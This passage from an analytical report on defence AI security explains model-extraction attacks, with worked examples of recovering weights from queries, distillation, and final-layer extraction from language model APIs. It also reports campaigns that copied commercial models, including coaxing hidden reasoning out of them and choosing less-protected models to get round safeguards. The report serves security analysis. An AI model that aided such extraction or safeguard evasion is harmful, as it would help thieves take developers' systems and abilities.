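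Inspectors can be given more access than ordinary users without receiving a copy of the weights. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher write a program to analyse the model and send it to the developer, who runs it and returns the results. For the drone's recogniser, an inspector might submit a program that tests whether it responds to the tank or to the snow. The ministry would check the program, run it on an isolated machine and release only a summary for each type of vehicle. Shevlane leaves open how detailed such results can be before they help someone rebuild the model. The inspector also has to trust that the ministry ran the program on the model used in the drone.

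*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) suggests safeguarding outside access with accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and escorted reading rooms for sensitive documents. It argues that outsiders can expose a developer's blind spots, but acknowledges that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry secrets between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements for defence. It argues against full public disclosure because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

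Structured access suits an auditor who can visit the owner's site better than an ally who has to use the model in combat. An allied headquarters could send questions to a language model hosted in the United States, as long as the connection held and Washington kept the account open. A drone over the front cannot rely on a connection, so it has to carry the model. Shevlane calls control over software on a user's own machine "an uphill struggle". One method he lists is to encrypt the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which the owner can store in trusted hardware. Security would then depend on something like Kerckhoffs's key, as long as the enemy cannot extract it from the hardware.

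### Planning for loss and trying to prevent it

The two arguments imply different policies for a defence ministry. If it expects to lose the model, it should spend its money on frequent retraining, extra sensors and tests that assume the enemy has the weights. Guarded rooms and monitored accounts make sense only if they will keep the enemy from getting the model for a useful period. Once a ministry publishes the weights, it can no longer control access to the model.

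Kerckhoffs required armies to choose ciphers that would stay secure if captured, but not to publish them, so a ministry can follow his principle and still restrict access. It could test the drone's recogniser as though the enemy already had it, and let auditors examine it only in a supervised room. The ministry has to choose between the two positions only when it decides whether to publish the recogniser.

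How far a ministry can rely on planning for theft depends on the model. If a recognition model is stolen, the ministry can make the stolen copy less useful by retraining its own version and adding a second sensor. If a hacking model is stolen, nothing the ministry does to its own version will take the ability away from the thief. The ministry can patch its own networks before the thief attacks them, but it cannot do the same for every hospital and power company the thief might attack instead.

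## Whether a model can be copied by querying it

Every answer a model returns rules out some of the ways the model could work. Whether an adversary can copy the model from its answers depends on what they want to reproduce, how much information each answer contains and how many queries they can make.

### Three degrees of copying

A copy matches the original's task accuracy if it does the same job about equally well. A high-fidelity copy also shares the original's mistakes. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output for every possible input. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reverse-engineering neural networks by disturbing the hardware that runs them, describes task accuracy as the easiest goal because the copier can ignore the original's mistakes. For many networks, a copier can't recover the original file weight for weight through queries alone. Swapping two neurons (the small units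 that make up a network's layers) along with their connections reorders the weights without changing any output, so the copier can't tell the two versions apart by querying them.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree often. Suppose a drone's recogniser and a copy of it each label 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If both give the same wrong labels to the same 100 images, the copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the original, is 100%. If they mislabel entirely different images, they disagree on 200 and fidelity is 80%. Either copy would work in an adversary's own drones, but only the first makes the same mistakes as the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore links accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance.

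### Solving for the weights

Theorists have worked on the problem since the early 1990s, but modern research on it began with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied models from the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts. Their simplest target was a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

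p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chooses the input x and the service returns the output p, so only the weights w and the constant b are unknown. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them.

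For example, an alarm might rate network traffic on two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: the amount of data leaving at night (x₁) and the age of the account sending it (x₂). The attacker does not know the alarm's weights, w = (2, −1), or its constant, b = 0.5.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
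| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

The attacker can now calculate the alarm's answer to any traffic without sending it. For (1, 1), the formula gives 0.818, which one more query would confirm. The queries have to differ in the right way. The attacker could not have worked out w₂ from (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), because x₂ is zero in all three.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. They also copied a model on Amazon's service that reads handwritten digits, using 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost about seven cents. The number of queries depended on the size of the model, not on the amount of training data.

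Neural networks took more work to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to approach a solution by repeated adjustment. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that matched the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. The team also copied a face recogniser with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, so a good copy can take fewer queries than the model has parameters.

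A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, has no such equation. But its end points often had different confidence scores, so the team could use the score to tell which path an input had taken. They mapped all 26 end points of a credit-scoring tree on BigML with 1,150 queries, changing one input value at a time.

### When the model returns only a label

The owner can hide the probabilities and return only the label. If the alarm sounds whenever p is at least 0.5, the three queries in the table return "alarm", "alarm" and "no alarm". Those answers fit the true weights, but also w = (0, −2) with b = 1 and infinitely many other combinations. A two-valued label carries at most one bit of information, whereas a probability given to three decimal places can carry almost ten.

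The attacker can still look for the line where the alarm switches on, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. The query (1, 0) sets off the alarm and (0, 1) does not, so the line crosses the path between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and ten such halvings locate it to within about a thousandth of the path's length. A second search along another path gives a second point, and two points determine the line. This takes about twenty queries instead of three. The attacker still cannot learn from labels alone how steeply the probability rises on either side of the line, because weights of (4, −2) with b = 1 put the line in the same place.

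When a simple model returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy it, using a search method that other researchers had devised in 2005 for spam filters. That is fifty times as many as they needed when the model also returned probabilities. They needed only 827 queries on average to train imperfect copies, which gave the same label as the original on more than 99% of inputs. Hiding a simple model's scores therefore slows an attacker but does not stop one who can automate the queries.

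### Training an imitation

The 827-query copies came from a method that also works on models with far too many parameters to solve for. The attacker sends some inputs, trains a student model on the answers, and then queries new inputs for which the student's top two labels score almost the same. The attacker chooses these inputs because answers near the boundary between two labels correct the student more than answers elsewhere.

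*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes an attack on an image model with several million weights, which its owner had trained on a billion images. The attackers trained their own model on the original's answers to their queries, which cut their model's error rate by 10%. The copy did not match the original perfectly, and more queries would not have fixed this, because training involves chance. Even the order in which a graphics processor adds up numbers can lead two training runs to different weights. Two copies trained on identical answers will therefore disagree on some inputs, so they cannot both match the original.

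For a language model, the inputs are prompts and the labels are its replies. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that attackers can clone capable language models using only pairs of instructions and responses.

An attacker does not need the owner's training data either. Random inputs can be enough to copy a simple model, but they work badly on an image recogniser, which gives nearly every grid of random dots the same label. Wang and Luan's survey lists data-free extraction as a separate class. In a typical version, the attacker also trains a generator, a model that produces artificial images, and rewards it for images on which the copy and the original disagree. The attacker trains the copy on the original's answers to those images, then repeats the cycle to find new disagreements. An enemy could use this method to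 copy a recogniser without first collecting photographs of the right tanks, but it would have to feed the artificial images into the recogniser as data, which is impossible with a drone in flight.

Some defence models are control policies, which steer a machine by taking in its situation, such as a drone's position and speed, and returning an action, such as a turn. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that can reconstruct the object detectors and path planners of self-driving cars through black-box access. It also cites extraction from models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that engineers often use for control.

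When a model controls a vehicle such as a drone, an enemy can watch and record its actions without a login. Suppose a drone turns at a rate of k₁ × (distance off course) + k₂ × (sideways speed). An observer could find k₁ and k₂ from two observations in sufficiently different situations. A neural network has far more unknowns, and observers on the ground record only the situations that happen to arise. They also have to guess the inputs, because they cannot read the drone's sensors.

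Small errors in a copied policy accumulate. If the copy chooses a different action in 1% of steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 37% chance of matching the original for 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). One wrong action may also take it into situations that nobody recorded. A copy that predicts a drone's next move well might therefore still predict its whole route badly.

### The last layer of a language model

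An imitation reproduces a model's behaviour with different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract actual weights from commercial language models, though only from the last layer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a list of h internal numbers, where h is called the model's hidden dimension or width. It then multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Because all the scores are computed from the same few thousand numbers, they cannot vary independently.

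A toy model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two. Its final layer uses the two internal numbers as the first two scores and their sum as the third. One prompt produces the scores (2, 1, 3) and another produces (0, 4, 4). A third produces (2, 5, 7), which is the sum of the first two. Every later answer will also be some combination of the first two, so all the answers lie on one plane even though each has three coordinates. An attacker could find an unknown width by counting the answers that are not combinations of earlier ones.

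Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1.4B, a model with public weights, and the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. Computer rounding hides exact combinations, so the team looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. The same calculation yields the final layer, but only up to a change of coordinates. For example, doubling the weights in W and halving the internal numbers leaves the scores the same.

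Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The team added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside R, the token that was already the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability and z an original score, then for each boosted token i

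z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query thus revealed four scores relative to R's. To find a width of 2,048, the team needed slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. This took over a million queries, which were cheap at OpenAI's prices.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
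| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI allowed the tests, confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The team chose not to extract the final layers of those models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time.

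OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove the bias option, or stop users from combining it with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities while keeping the bias option does not prevent the attack. The team could still work out the scores by adjusting the biases until a different token came out on top, though this took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

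The attack recovered only the final layer, a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, for example, that layer holds about 131 million weights (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. They left open whether such attacks threaten a model's owner more than ordinary distillation does.

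### Copying a language model for mission-critical use

*Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an IEEE security conference, describes how to copy a whole model, starting from its final layer. It concerns language models for satellite operations, command and control, military decision support and cyber defence. The attack assumes a poorly protected interface that reveals the scores of the most likely tokens. The researchers reconstructed the final layer with fewer than 10,000 queries, again using singular values, then trained student models on an open-source dataset to replace the remaining layers. The attack took less than 24 GPU-hours and did not trigger the interface's rate limits.

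A six-layer student model reproduced 97.6% of its six-layer teacher's "hidden-state geometry", the pattern of the model's internal numbers. The student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.31% higher than the teacher's. A four-layer student performed comparably, had 18.1% fewer weights, and ran 17.1% faster.

These figures are weak evidence about the models on classified networks. The six-layer teacher is far smaller than those models, and similar internal numbers do not guarantee the same answers. The paper also reports a negative log-likelihood of 7.58 for the student. If this is an average per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, it corresponds to a perplexity of e^7.58, or nearly 2,000. In that case, the student predicted the next token about as well as an even guess among 2,000 candidates, and the teacher, whose perplexity was only 7% lower, did little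 better on that text. Exposed scores evidently make the structure of a small model easy to copy, but an adversary could not count on 10,000 queries to yield a useful copy of a large one.

### Exact recovery of small networks

To build a functionally equivalent copy, an attacker has to find every weight that matters, or an equivalent set. Cryptographers have made the most progress on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of such a network's output consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

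Suppose a network has one input and one neuron and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1). An attacker who queries it at x = 0, 1 and 2 gets 0, 1 and 3. If the attacker knows that there is only one neuron, the last two answers give a line with a slope of 2 that reaches zero at x = 0.5, where the neuron switches on. The slope and the switching point reveal the weight, 2, and the constant, −1.

With hundreds of inputs, the attacker measures how the slope changes across a bend in each input direction, which gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. A separate step finds the sign, which determines the side of the bend where the neuron is active. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

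*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) developed this approach with techniques for breaking ciphers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method recovered a network of 100,000 weights with about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. But it also reports that the time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and that the method failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues copied networks with eight layers of eight neurons each. Their copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's across 73% of the input space. Those networks had between about 7,000 and 25,000 weights, while a small drone recogniser has a few million.

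These attacks also depend on extensive access. They assume the attacker knows the network's design, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the raw output to about 16 significant digits, compared with two in a score such as "tank, 0.91".

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copies a convolutional network, a common type of image recogniser, without knowing its design beforehand. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. The attacker can work out the design from the sizes and positions of the patches. The researchers recovered the design and weights of one small network, with only two convolutional layers, from its raw outputs in under three minutes, using about 1.5 million queries. They cite an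 earlier attack that extracted deeper convolutional networks layer by layer, but it required the design as well as the raw outputs.

Recovering a model exactly is much harder when the attacker sees only its output labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always active can halt such an attack, because the attacker cannot observe it switching off. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches it off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. They avoided this problem by working out the neuron's weights from its effect on the next layer.

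*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the same researchers recovered trained networks in September 2026 using only the labels the networks output. They needed about 5.3 billion queries for a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and about 106 billion for one with six. The two extra layers added about 500 weights to a network of some 13,500. The number of queries rose twentyfold because the researchers collected twenty times as many points on the boundary between two labels where a neuron switches on or off. At 30 frames a second, a captured drone would take more than five years to answer 5.3 billion queries and over a century to answer 106 billion.

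The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers. The originals had learned to sort pictures of digits or clothing, so the agreement on real pictures could differ. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made a slow step in the calculations several orders of magnitude faster, including on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Faster calculation helps an attacker who already has the model's answers, but collecting those answers accounted for nearly all of the queries in the attacks by Ito and colleagues.

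Most language models are transformers, whose neurons respond along smooth curves and have no sharp bends for an attacker to find. Two papers from August 2026 describe methods that measure the curvature instead. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked single blocks inside small image transformers. With 8,193 queries, they recovered most of the directions in which a block's neurons respond. They then used further queries to fit the block's other weights. With the rebuilt block in place, the model gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding the block's outputs or adding noise to them disrupted the recovery only until the researchers changed the spacing of their queries.

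The first stage takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs to the block. A block with 64 inputs therefore takes 8,193 queries, and one with 4,096 inputs would take about 34 million. Shi and Fu (2026) worked on blocks, or parts of blocks, from the open language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. Their copies' typical error was below 1% when the block computed at high precision and below 5% at lower precision. At lower precision, no copy matched every stored weight.

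Both attacks require the attacker to choose a block's input and read its output directly. An ordinary user can reach a block only through the layers around it, and Shi and Fu state that working out the block's responses from the model's final output remains an unsolved problem. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that direct access could arise when an owner splits a model between machines. If an army ran some layers in a vehicle and sent the results to headquarters, which ran the rest, whoever captured the vehicle might gain such access.

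### Which defence models are exposed

The defence models that are easiest to copy are simple ones that return precise scores. An agency might use a logistic model or a decision tree to rate network traffic or rank intelligence leads, and an intruder with an ordinary account could copy it almost perfectly with a few thousand queries. If the model returned only labels, the intruder might need fifty times as many queries, but a script could still send them quickly unless someone noticed.

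Attackers cannot yet exactly recover an intrusion detector built on a large neural network, but they could train an imitation by sending traffic from any machine on the network and observing whether it gets through. Each attempt reveals only that one result, and attempts that trigger the alarm may expose the attacker. A detector that reported its scores to every user would reveal much more per query.

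An enemy can hardly query the reconnaissance drone's recogniser until it captures the drone. On a laboratory bench, a captured module running at 30 frames a second could process about 2.6 million queries a day. That is more queries than Liu, Ma and colleagues used to recover their small network, and it would give the enemy plenty of material for training an imitation. But exact recovery of a full-sized recogniser would also require raw, high-precision outputs and a way to feed in numbers directly, since pointing the camera at a screen is far too imprecise.

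The risk of someone copying a language model on a closed network through queries depends on what its interface returns. The final-layer attack needs adjustable biases or visible scores, so it doesn't work through a chat window that shows only text. Someone with a stolen login could still attempt distillation, although the large number of queries would be easier to notice on a model that serves a few analysts than on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. No published method recovers all the weights of such a model through its ordinary interface, so an adversary who wants the original weights has to steal the file.

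Enemies can learn about a machine's control policy without querying it, by recording what the machine does. They could easily reconstruct a simple steering rule from such recordings. With a neural network policy, they would more likely get a rough imitation, good enough to anticipate common manoeuvres but unreliable in situations they had never recorded.

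## What copying campaigns against commercial models have obtained

The largest known attempts to copy AI models by querying them have targeted commercial language models, and most of the accused are rival developers in China. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the American companies that own the models and from the US government. This evidence is stronger on how many queries the copiers sent than on how much the copying improved their own models.

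### The first accusations

In early 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later, Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

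Anthropic reported far larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three laboratories used resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

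MiniMax sent over 13 million of those requests, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Most of the requests targeted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

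Anthropic expressed high confidence in each attribution. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's post does not include the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. None of the three laboratories had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

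In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of copying its models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covers 28.8 million exchanges made through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA (the civilian agency for cyber defence) made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

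The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the number of queries shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, and much of what it collected may have added little. Some details also look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

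The agencies recommend that American AI companies do three things:

1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
2. Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over many services may look harmless to each of them.

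Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes signs of copying, such as accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user. It advises companies to check customers' identities more strictly, and says they can also vary the style of their models' answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or secretly switch suspected copiers to a weaker model.

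Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the advisory's accusations as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Liu added that China opposes politicising trade and technology, and that doing so would hold back AI everywhere. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

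The charge of politicising has some substance, because American developers have also trained on each other's outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised extraction from US systems that serves a foreign adversary, so the term would not cover xAI's conduct. The American answer is that it matters where the extracted abilities end up. Just Security bases its case for government action on keeping them out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which can draw on civilian technology through a policy called military-civil fusion.

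### Anthropic's figures for seven laboratories

Anthropic published much larger counts the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and now accused seven laboratories. The table compares these figures with those from February. All are minimums.

| Laboratory | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
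| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | Not accused | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection. The 151 million for Alibaba overlaps with the 28.8 million that Anthropic reported in June, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

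At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one request every 100 seconds from each account. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

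The two laboratories without a count collected transcripts less directly. SenseTime paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service existed to collect its customers' conversations.

Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which would speed up its research even if no Qwen model were ever trained on Claude's answers.

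Zhipu's campaign comes closest to a military concern. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, the company used public lists of software flaws to write hacking exercises and tried to collect leading American models' solutions to them. It started with Anthropic's Fable but gave up on that model because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those were less well protected.

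### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The most detailed accusations concern Moonshot. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model had written the replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and companies hide that text because it makes good training material. Anthropic sends the customer only a reference to the text, which lets Claude pick up its earlier thinking in the next message. Moonshot used these references in new conversations to get Claude to reproduce the full text.

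Independent researchers had found a similar weakness. They got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the hidden reasoning of stronger ones, and OpenAI confirmed the routes they reported, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. The Stack's *Stolen valor* says the research implicated both Moonshot and Z.ai. Little of the evidence against those two companies comes from sources other than competitors and governments, and this research is part of it.

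On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign against the company's own models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. On 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, or about four each, far too few to stand out by volume. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it is not sure that all the operators belonged to one group. It did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

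In July Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The dates partly support the denial, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign against OpenAI peaked. Most of what that campaign obtained therefore came too late for K3.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Fable had been public for just over five weeks when K3 came out, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in training, but it would have had to build most of K3 beforehand. Anthropic's September report also fits the claim poorly, because it describes campaigns against Opus models and mentions only one laboratory, Zhipu, trying to copy Fable. The agencies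 may have evidence that Anthropic left out. The denial covers only the making of K3, so Moonshot could have harvested Claude's reasoning for other models without contradicting it.

### How much the copying helped

A developer would have to train a model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results to measure what distillation added. Only Moonshot could do that for Kimi, and only Alibaba for Qwen. Outsiders have to rely on experiments with other models and on the traces that copying leaves.

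OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes an experiment on how much a copier gains from seeing a model's hidden reasoning. A teacher model worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two student models from the same starting model. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and a record of the teacher's tool use.

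After this first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Its advantage narrowed after OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that this student then led only with the most computing power tested, and that the other did better when both had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result as an advantage that persisted at higher "inference budgets", meaning the computation a model may spend on a task. A state that wanted a hacking model could pay for that much computation, so the remaining advantage might matter more to a state than to a small criminal group.

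OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a copier obtains, and it has since strengthened that protection. But both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures only what the hidden reasoning adds, not the full value of distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that after further reinforcement learning, data from ordinary use of a model improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

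Further training takes chips. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the copier collects and partly on the computing power available to train on them. Anthropic made a similar point in February when defending American export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It argued that China's rapid progress depends in significant part on copied abilities, and that copying on this scale needs advanced chips.

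In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a company cannot prevent a copied model from gaining hacking skill just by refusing questions about hacking. Anthropic's report gives no test scores for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unclear.

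The amount of data copied is a poor guide to how much it helps the copier. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 useful tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 151 billion tokens. Developers first train a large language model on trillions of tokens of general text, so the copied material would be a small part of the training data. It would still be a very large collection of worked examples for the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. Copied material could therefore account for much of a model's coding skill despite being a small share of its data.

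Other researchers have looked for signs of copying in the finished models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a test in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get Chinese models to talk about their origins, then ranked the models by how strongly the answers suggested distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Both ranked at or near the top. Jamestown Foundation also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones.

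These clues make some distillation likely, but they do not show how much it helped. A model can also learn to call itself Claude from chatbot conversations that other people posted online. And a copier that removed every mention of Claude from its data would pass the test and still get the full benefit.

Estimates of how much distillation has contributed overall still rest on judgement. Elbaum considers the contribution significant, while Fedasiuk thinks China would keep progressing without distillation, only more slowly. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument that the gains may not last, because companies relying on copied abilities will be in difficulty as detection improves. So far, the laboratories have replaced banned accounts too quickly for detection to have that effect. The public evidence fits Fedasiuk's view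 better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, though it does not rule out a large effect on particular skills such as coding.

### What carries over to defence models

The copiers got in through accounts they could buy, fake or steal, but a classified network has no resellers to sell them accounts. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public. That counts in favour of narrow access, but Anthropic could count only the attempts it noticed, and Opus was an easier target because the copiers could reach it through any reseller.

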